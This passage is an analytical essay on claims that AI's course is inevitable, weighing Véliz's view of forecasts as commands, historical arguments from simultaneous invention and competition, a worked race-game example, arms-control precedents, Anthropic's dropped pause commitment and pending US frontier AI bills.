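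Oldenburg and Papyshev also see determinism in regulation. Their examples include the EU's rules, which sort AI systems by risk before anyone has used them, and President Biden's 2023 executive order, which set a regulatory threshold based on the amount of computation used in training. This stretches the term too far. Fire codes also classify buildings in advance, but the people who write them don't believe that fires are inevitable. Oldenburg and Papyshev say they cannot explain how the three camps' ideas might reach policymakers, so they account for influence no better than Leach does.

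In *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine*, Pérez-Urbina (2025) coded, sentence by sentence, the language of 14 texts that leading AI executives published between 2017 and 2025. The paper illustrates the coding with a model sentence: "Technology will usher in an era of prosperity for all mankind." It receives one code for treating technology as the driver of progress and another for promising a utopian future. Technology is the subject of the sentence, "will" is unqualified, and no person makes a decision. Pérez-Urbina found that the dominant pattern in the executives' texts was to combine utopian promises with claims of inevitable progress. Another common tactic was to admit a risk and then propose more technology as the answer.

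The executives differed widely, though, and moved further apart after the launch of ChatGPT. This is a reason to be cautious about Zuboff's picture of inevitabilism as Silicon Valley's common ideology. Pérez-Urbina draws on recent writing about technological determinism and on Morozov's earlier idea of "solutionism", the habit of treating social problems as if each had a technical fix. Pérez-Urbina deliberately makes no claim about how the executives' words affect their readers.

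### Forecasts as commands

Véliz's book *Prophecy* (2026) covers prediction from the oracle at Delphi to machine learning. Its central lesson is that "predictions are often power moves disguised as quests for knowledge", as quoted in The Philosopher's *Prediction, Power, and the Fight for the Future* (2026).

In The Maybe's *Beware the AI Prophets*, Carissa Véliz argues that a prediction is a command disguised as a description. In McBrien, Véliz and Patja's *Prophecy, Prediction, and Power with Carissa Véliz* (2026), a podcast interview, she argues that "It will rain tomorrow" sounds like a description of the world but is at best an educated guess, because there are no facts about what has not happened yet. She then draws on the philosopher J. L. Austin, who pointed out that people use some sentences to perform actions, as when an official marries a couple by pronouncing them married. Likewise,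 someone who tells a friend it will rain is usually telling the friend to take an umbrella.

Véliz applies this argument to technology executives in *Prophecy* (2026), a conversation with her colleague Caroline Green. In her example, an executive with AI to sell announces that everyone will soon be using AI for everything. Listeners take the executive's wealth and success as a sign of authority, accept the prediction as fact, and buy the product for fear of missing out. Companies reorganise around it and investors back it, until the prediction comes true because people acted on it. Véliz wants people to hear such predictions as "invitations for defiance" and to ask whether they want the future on offer.

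The mechanism works only where people can respond to the forecast. A weather forecast doesn't affect the rain, but when a financial agency predicts trouble for a country, investors may pull out and cause it. MacKenzie had made a similar argument about Moore's law, with less suspicion of anyone's motives. Véliz asks Green whether people are "sleepwalking into a nightmare", which sounds like Winner, but she doesn't mention him or Zuboff in either interview. Besides Austin, she appeals to Hannah Arendt, who compared arguing with a tyrant's predictions to arguing with a murderer who says his victim will be dead tomorrow, when the thing to do is rescue the victim.

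Véliz's premise that there are no facts about the future is open to dispute. Martin Cohen, who reviewed the book for The Philosopher, objects that two plus two will still equal four tomorrow. Philosophers have argued since Aristotle about whether a statement about tomorrow's sea battle is already true or false, and Véliz may be right that it is neither. But the answer matters little here, because a forecast can deserve belief without being a fact. In her conversation with The Maybe, Véliz herself imagines a weather app that gives a 60 per cent chance of rain on days when it does rain 60 per cent of the time. By an ordinary test that app forecasts well, and anyone can apply the same test to an executive by looking up old predictions. The premise applies equally to an astronomer predicting an eclipse and an astrologer predicting a death, so it gives no reason to doubt one forecast about AI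 more than another.

Véliz doesn't keep to it either. When Green asks about the risk of extinction, she replies that AI much smarter than human beings is very far away. That is a forecast, and her evidence for it is thin. She points out that the best language models make mistakes no person would make, but this doesn't show how fast the models are improving. She also tells Green that experts are no better than anyone else at predicting where their field is going. Warburton, in *When tech bros predict the future boo loudly*, is sympathetic to her but thinks technology leaders are much more likely than outsiders to know what comes next. Forecasters with a stake in the outcome can still be well informed, as the solar panel makers were.

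The causal chain needs testing too. *Self-fulfilling Prophecies in Practical and Automated Prediction* draws on the sociologist Robert Merton, who coined the term "self-fulfilling prophecy" in 1948 for a false belief about a situation that leads people to behave in ways that make the belief true. A run on a sound bank fits this definition exactly, because the bank would have survived if nobody had believed the rumour that it was failing. The spread of AI is harder to classify. Some customers bought AI because they feared being left behind, others because it was useful to them, and Véliz gives no way of telling how many would have bought it without the prophecy.

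Forecasts can provoke the opposite of what they predict, as one of Véliz's own stories shows. *What Ancient Prophets and AI Have In Common* recounts how Muhammad Ali predicted that his 1971 fight with Joe Frazier would be "no contest". Stung, Frazier fought harder than ever and won. Warnings are also awkward for Véliz's theory. MIRI's staff hope their prediction will prove false, and if it contains a command, the command is to stop. Véliz objects that people use such warnings as a trump card, and she mentions philosophers who have argued that the danger would justify total surveillance. Her objection is reasonable, but it concerns the policies people defend with a forecast, not whether the forecast helps to fulfil itself.

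### Steering and refusal

These scholars agree that people can change AI's course but disagree about what to do. Leach wants laws that could slow development or limit the power of the companies. Oldenburg and Papyshev prefer to start small. They want governments to test rules in pilot programmes, revise them based on the results, involve the public, and make it easier for people harmed by AI to complain and get redress. They consider the objection that a society cannot learn from a catastrophe it does not survive. They reply that most AI failures so far have been visible and correctable, but they leave open whether that will continue.

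Véliz would allow predictions about populations, for public health and similar purposes, but not about individuals in hiring or the courts. She also advises readers to cultivate friendships, read novels and care less about worldly power, because prophets have little to offer people who are not afraid of the future. Cohen thinks this comes close to opting out, and asks whether people trying to stop the bombing of civilians are wrong to be interested in power.

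*Resisting, Refusing, Reclaiming, Reimagining*, an October 2025 paper, collects cases of people defying claims that AI is inevitable and sorts them under the four verbs of its title. Its references range from the 2023 Hollywood writers' strike to Masakhane, a grassroots network of Africans building language technology for African languages. The two have little in common politically, since the writers were limiting what studios could do with AI, while Masakhane's members are making their own AI tools. The paper cites neither Zuboff nor Winner.

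*How to be ‘anti-AI’ in the 21st century* (2025), a debate piece in the journal *Global Political Economy*, goes further by calling AI "irredeemably harmful, seemingly inevitable, yet open to contestation", and sets out a range of ways to oppose it. Describing AI as only "seemingly" inevitable is a rejection of determinism about its development. But the piece still appears to be determinist about AI's effects, since "irredeemably" implies that no change of design, ownership or law could make AI do more good than harm.

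That combination is coherent. Many governments have banned asbestos because its fibres damage lungs regardless of who owns the factory, and they aren't called determinists for it. Refusing a technology outright almost requires believing that the harm is inherent in it, because someone who thought better rules would fix the harm would ask for those instead. Winner argues in the same way about the atom bomb. But he was writing about a single weapon, and "AI" covers text-to-speech software and hospital image analysis as well as chatbots, with no obvious feature that makes all of them harmful. If the harm comes instead from how companies now gather data, use energy and treat workers, then it is serious but fixable, because laws and owners can change.

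Anyone who accepts the word also has no reason to care how engineers design a system once a society has adopted it, yet the tomato harvester's electronic sorters showed how much design decisions can matter. DAIR's researchers avoid this problem by refusing particular systems because of what those systems do, so they can still help design others.

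## Does the critique refute the claim that AI's course is fixed?

People with no commercial interest in AI can also believe that its course is fixed. Some conclude from the history of invention that if one scientist declines to make a discovery, another soon will. Others think that competition between companies and countries forces everyone to adopt whatever works. Zuboff and Véliz mostly explain why executives talk of inevitability, which does not refute either argument.

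### The replaceable inventor

Winner sets out the argument from discovery in *Autonomous Technology*, with some sympathy. The anthropologist A. L. Kroeber found that two or more people had independently produced each of several advances at about the same time, including the telegraph, the telephone, photography and the periodic law of the elements. Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray arrived at the telephone in 1876, and Kroeber thought that without them somebody else would have got there within a year or two. He called this determinism, though of a limited kind. He thought that a culture in a certain condition will produce certain inventions, not that the date of the telephone had been fixed from the beginning of time.

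The physicist Werner Heisenberg drew a moral conclusion from the same idea. In August 1945 the Allies were holding him with other German scientists, among them Otto Hahn, who had discovered uranium fission. When they heard about Hiroshima, Hahn was so shaken that the others feared he would harm himself. Heisenberg, by his own later account, argued that Hahn bore no special guilt, because Enrico Fermi or Frédéric Joliot might have found fission a few years later if Hahn had not, just as Poincaré or Lorentz would have found relativity without Einstein. Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, wrote in 1947 that scientists who suppressed such work would only hand it to "the most irresponsible and most venal of our engineers".

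The French sociologist Jacques Ellul made the most sweeping version of the argument. He held that "technique", his word for the whole body of efficient methods, augments itself. Each advance makes others possible, as the internal combustion engine did for the car and the submarine, so progress accelerates and no individual's decision affects it. But Ellul claimed this only for techniques taken together, and accepted that any single one may run into barriers. Winner also points out that the argument depends on people everywhere being willing to seek out and use innovations. A ban that people obey removes that willingness for one technology. Ellul's theory is compatible with a world where people keep inventing without developing frontier AI, although that exception would be hard to maintain if AI came to drive progress in every other field.

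Heisenberg's example shows a gap in his reasoning. Hahn discovered fission on a laboratory bench, but building the bomb took the United States about two billion dollars and well over 100,000 workers. Germany had both Hahn and Heisenberg and never came close to building one. So even when a discovery is more or less inevitable, a government still has to decide whether to pay for the technology.

Simultaneous invention is also evidence about what happens when people act separately. If Fermi would have done what Hahn declined to do, Hahn could not have prevented the discovery of fission by abstaining, but an agreement among Hahn, Fermi and Joliot might still have delayed it. Leo Szilard tried this kind of coordination in early 1939 by asking fellow physicists to keep their results on chain reactions secret. Joliot refused and published that spring. The following year, during the war, American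 physicists agreed to withhold such papers. Coordination was hard and came too late to keep fission itself secret, but it was possible even though each physicist was replaceable.

### Competition

The political scientist Allan Dafoe gives a reason to expect such agreements to be rare. In *On Technological Determinism* (2015), he argues that military and economic competition can force societies and their technologies onto a narrow range of paths. A state that rejects a decisive weapon risks defeat, and a company that rejects a cheaper process risks bankruptcy. Over time, the states and companies that survive are those that adopted what worked, regardless of what anyone wanted. This version of determinism is harder to dismiss than the one MacKenzie and Wajcman rejected, because the pressure it describes comes from other people and doesn't require technology to have any logic of its own.

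Dafoe thought that whether constructivism or determinism fits depends largely on the scale of analysis. A historian studying one bicycle firm over ten years will find people making choices, while one studying the great powers over two centuries may find that they all ended up with railways and artillery. He also hoped that taking determinism seriously would improve people's ability to shape technology.

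Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *The future of AI is already written*, apply both arguments to AI with far fewer reservations. They founded Mechanize. Its launch announcement, quoted in *You Better Mechanize*, promised training data and simulated workplaces to "enable the full automation of the economy". Their essay ends by inviting software engineers to apply for jobs. Like the solar panel makers, they have an interest in their forecast but could still be right.

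Barnett and colleagues predict that humanity will develop roughly the same technologies in roughly the same order whatever anyone chooses. For example, Charles Martin Hall and Paul Héroult discovered the same way of smelting aluminium in 1886, on opposite sides of the Atlantic. The Aztecs and the Spanish, after more than 10,000 years apart, both had irrigation, street grids, currency and professional armies. Barnett and colleagues accept that a society can do without a technology that has good substitutes, such as nuclear power, but think it cannot do without one that offers quick and overwhelming advantages. They explain the apparent exception of human cloning by saying that a clone would take decades to benefit anybody, and that only about one generation has passed since cloning became feasible.

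They argue that AI has no substitute because a machine could in principle perform any task. A cleaner with better tools still has to be in the room, but a factory could make a thousand robots to clean a thousand rooms. They conclude that systems that replace workers will outcompete systems that assist them, and that a company can only choose whether to speed this up or wait for others to do it.

Barnett and colleagues use history selectively. They list the wheel among the inventions that distant civilisations shared, but the peoples of ancient Mexico put wheels on small figurines and never built carts. Hero of Alexandria's steam engine likewise remained a toy. *No True Scotland* collects premodern cases of divergence and argues that technology has more viable branches than people tend to assume. Barnett and colleagues also treat nuclear weapons as the true test of whether humanity can control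 a technology. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have the bomb by the 1970s. Nine countries have it now, and South Africa built six bombs and dismantled them. Treaties, pressure and security guarantees kept many capable countries from acquiring the bomb, though they didn't persuade the great powers to disarm.

Barnett and colleagues also concede more than their essay's title suggests, since they allow that people may be able to delay a transformative technology or regulate its use. A twenty-year delay would matter a good deal to everyone working during those years. If the cleaning robots do come, people will still face Winner's question of how to design and arrange a technology after adopting it. Luke Drago, who co-founded another AI company, makes a related reply in *Technocalvinism*, arguing that people can choose to develop some technologies ahead of others.

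### Chips, money and trend lines

Frontier AI needs far more equipment than the telephone did. Bell and Gray could each work with a few assistants. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) describes leading AI research as concentrated in a small number of very large corporations and their financial backers. Scott Franklin, a Republican congressman who co-sponsored a federal AI bill in July 2026, also said the bill focused on "the handful of companies" developing the most advanced models (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). A government that wants to limit frontier training has few developers to watch, and all of them need huge numbers of chips.

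This weakens the analogy with simultaneous invention, but only at the frontier and perhaps only for a time. Ideas still spread between companies, and as methods improve, a model that once needed a giant data centre needs much less. Chips also get past export controls. In December 2026, members of Congress questioned NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, over the alleged diversion of its chips to China through a company called Megaspeed. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that Huang denied knowing of any diversion. Smuggling of this kind would show that export controls are porous but still impose a real constraint, since buyers would have little reason to smuggle chips they could easily get at home.

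Barnett and colleagues infer from NVIDIA's revenue that enough computing power to train a model like OpenAI's GPT-4 existed only from about 2020. They note that OpenAI trained GPT-4 two years later, and take this as a sign that inventions follow quickly once their prerequisites exist. But one prerequisite was a stock of chips that somebody had to buy, and the speed with which GPT-4 followed is no reason to think those chips had to exist by 2020.

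Any argument from a steady trend in AI's capabilities has the same problem, because the trend could come from a process that nobody can influence or from people who keep increasing their effort. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) cites a 2020 paper by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, who estimated that research productivity across the economy may be halving about every 13 years. At that rate, researchers would have to double their total effort every 13 years to keep progress constant. Bloom's team found that maintaining Moore's law, the prediction about computer chips that MacKenzie called self-fulfilling, took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Even if AI systems do most of the research in future, those systems will still need chips and electricity.

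Showing that AI's trend is independent of investment and policy would require a period when either changed sharply and the trend did not. A period in which spending rose throughout can't show this. That is no reason to expect the trend to stop while investment continues. People who expected growth to level off have also made bad forecasts. In 2005 the physicist Theodore Modis fitted a flattening curve to internet adoption and expected it to settle at around 72 per cent, but Fisher and Severini put American use at about 92 per cent and rising.

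### When belief decides the outcome

Fisher and Severini mostly compare the assumptions behind rival forecasts about AI, but they also point out that people who are convinced that artificial general intelligence (AGI) is coming have a powerful reason to build it first. AGI means AI that matches or surpasses human intelligence across a range of tasks. If AGI does become inevitable, they write, this will be largely because enough powerful competitors believed it was. Véliz's account of prediction concentrates on its effect on customers and investors, whereas Fisher and Severini describe its effect on competitors.

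An example with invented numbers shows when this can happen. Two developers each choose whether to restrain themselves or race, without knowing what the other will do. The table gives one developer's payoff.

| | Rival restrains | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Restrain | 4 | 0 |
| Race | 3 | 2 |

Let *p* be the chance that the rival restrains. Restraint then yields 4*p* on average, and racing yields 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or *p* + 2. Restraint is better when 4*p* > *p* + 2, that is, when *p* is above 2/3. A developer who puts the chance at 80 per cent expects 3.2 from restraint and 2.8 from racing, and so holds back. If confident talk of an unstoppable race lowers that estimate to 60 per cent, the developer expects 2.4 from restraint and 2.6 from racing, and so races, even though the payoffs for each outcome are the same. If both developers reason this way, each gets 2 instead of the 4 each would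 have got if both had held back.

If the payoff from racing against a restrained rival is 5 instead, racing yields 3*p* + 2 on average, which is greater than 4*p* for any possible *p*. Even a developer who is certain that the rival will hold back does better by racing, so criticism of inevitabilism would not change the developer's choice. Only different incentives could change it. For instance, a penalty of 2 for racing would cut the payoffs from racing to 3 and 0, making restraint the better choice if there were any chance that the rival would hold back.

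Nobody has established which case is closer to reality. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) sets out the inequalities that separate them and leaves the question open for AI. Some theoretical work supports the idea that beliefs matter. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models two states deciding whether to race towards superintelligence. In that model, certainty that superintelligence is possible encourages racing, while moderate uncertainty makes a pause rational under a wider range of conditions. A smaller prize for the winner also makes a pause easier to sustain.

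Beliefs about who is ahead may also matter. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), people chose between safe and unsafe development in a simulated race, and falling behind made them more likely to choose the unsafe option. American politicians often encourage the fear of falling behind. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) describes how they invoke a race with China to argue for light regulation, as Senator Ted Cruz did when announcing a 2025 hearing on "Winning the AI Race".

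### What rivals have agreed to limit

Military rivals have sometimes escaped this trap. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit defences against ballistic missiles to two sites each, which they later cut to one. Each side feared that the other's shield would force it to build more missiles. These defences were very expensive and had obvious military value. They depended on enormous radars that took years to build and that satellites could see. In 1983 American satellites spotted an illegal radar near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, and in 1989 the Soviet government admitted the violation and agreed to take the radar down. The treaty held for thirty years, until the United States withdrew in 2002. Barnett and colleagues could fairly call this a delay, though a long one.

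The Biological Weapons Convention, opened for signature in the same year, was more ambitious and less successful. It banned the weapons outright but provided for no routine inspections. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly ran a programme that employed tens of thousands of people. Germs are cheap to grow, and a weapons laboratory can pass for a vaccine plant. Most countries have not built such weapons anyway, partly because they are hard to control and add little to a nuclear arsenal.

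Training a frontier model is expensive, like missile defence, and to some extent as visible, because large data centres draw a lot of power and take time to build. But satellite images can't show what the chips inside are computing. AI is also closer to germ weapons in one respect: once a model has been trained, anyone who steals a copy can run it on far less hardware than the training took. Its military value may exceed that of either. Above all, neither missile defence nor germ weapons had a mass market, while AI companies have paying customers in every industry. The missile treaty shows that rivals sometimes limit a costly and useful military technology, but it gives much less reason to expect them to limit one that is also making their economies richer.

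Recent school bans on phones show that people can reverse a use of a technology after it has become normal, and some people cite them as a more hopeful precedent. But the pupils still have phones at home, and companies still make them.

### A dropped pause and three bills

In 2023 Anthropic published a safety policy that many readers took as a promise to pause AI development if it could not keep its models' risks acceptably low. It dropped that commitment on 24 February 2026. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) cites a "collective action problem": if one developer paused and others did not, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Wiener had made much the same argument about cybernetics. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen but thought it likely enough to prepare for, so its decision rested partly on a forecast about its rivals. The policy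 also cites slow government action and safeguards that no company could provide alone, such as security against the most capable state hackers.

The old promise was weaker than it looked because it contained an escape clause, as Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. By the policy's second version, this clause let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was reaching the same capabilities without equivalent protection. As they describe the change, Anthropic used to start from strong future safeguards and could relax them if rivals did not match them. It now starts from weaker ones and will strengthen them if rivals do the same or if it has a clear lead. It has kept the safeguards already in place. Williams and Freund doubted that the company would ever have paused, but they worry that others will use its decision as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. In the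 illustration, weaker commitments would lower *p* for everyone.

A developer that offers to restrain itself if its rivals do is describing the game in which the payoff for racing alone is 3. Anthropic also had a commercial reason to describe its position that way, since a pause would have cost it revenue. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that the heads of both Anthropic and Google DeepMind had suggested that no single company could slow down without regulation. If they mean it, a law that bound both companies would assure each that the other would slow down too.

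Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on the new policy, thought in February that sufficient regulation did not look likely. Congress has since become more ambitious but has done little to prove him wrong. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in mid-September that none of the eleven had reached the House floor. By 4 December, Hashim and colleagues counted three serious bills on frontier AI, all of which would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

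Of the three bills, Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model, which Hashim and colleagues say would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current practice. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, is the only one with support from both parties, with one Republican backer. It would let the government limit how fast capabilities grow, or how much developers put into building frontier models. Most of its measures would take effect after 18 months, but emergency powers to halt a model would apply almost at once.

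None of the three bills is law. The present Congress ends in early January 2027, and any bill it hasn't passed by then will lapse, so the sponsors will probably have to reintroduce theirs under the incoming Democratic majority. If a later Congress capped the computing power that developers may use for training, the cap would also provide the missing evidence on how far AI's progress depends on computing power.
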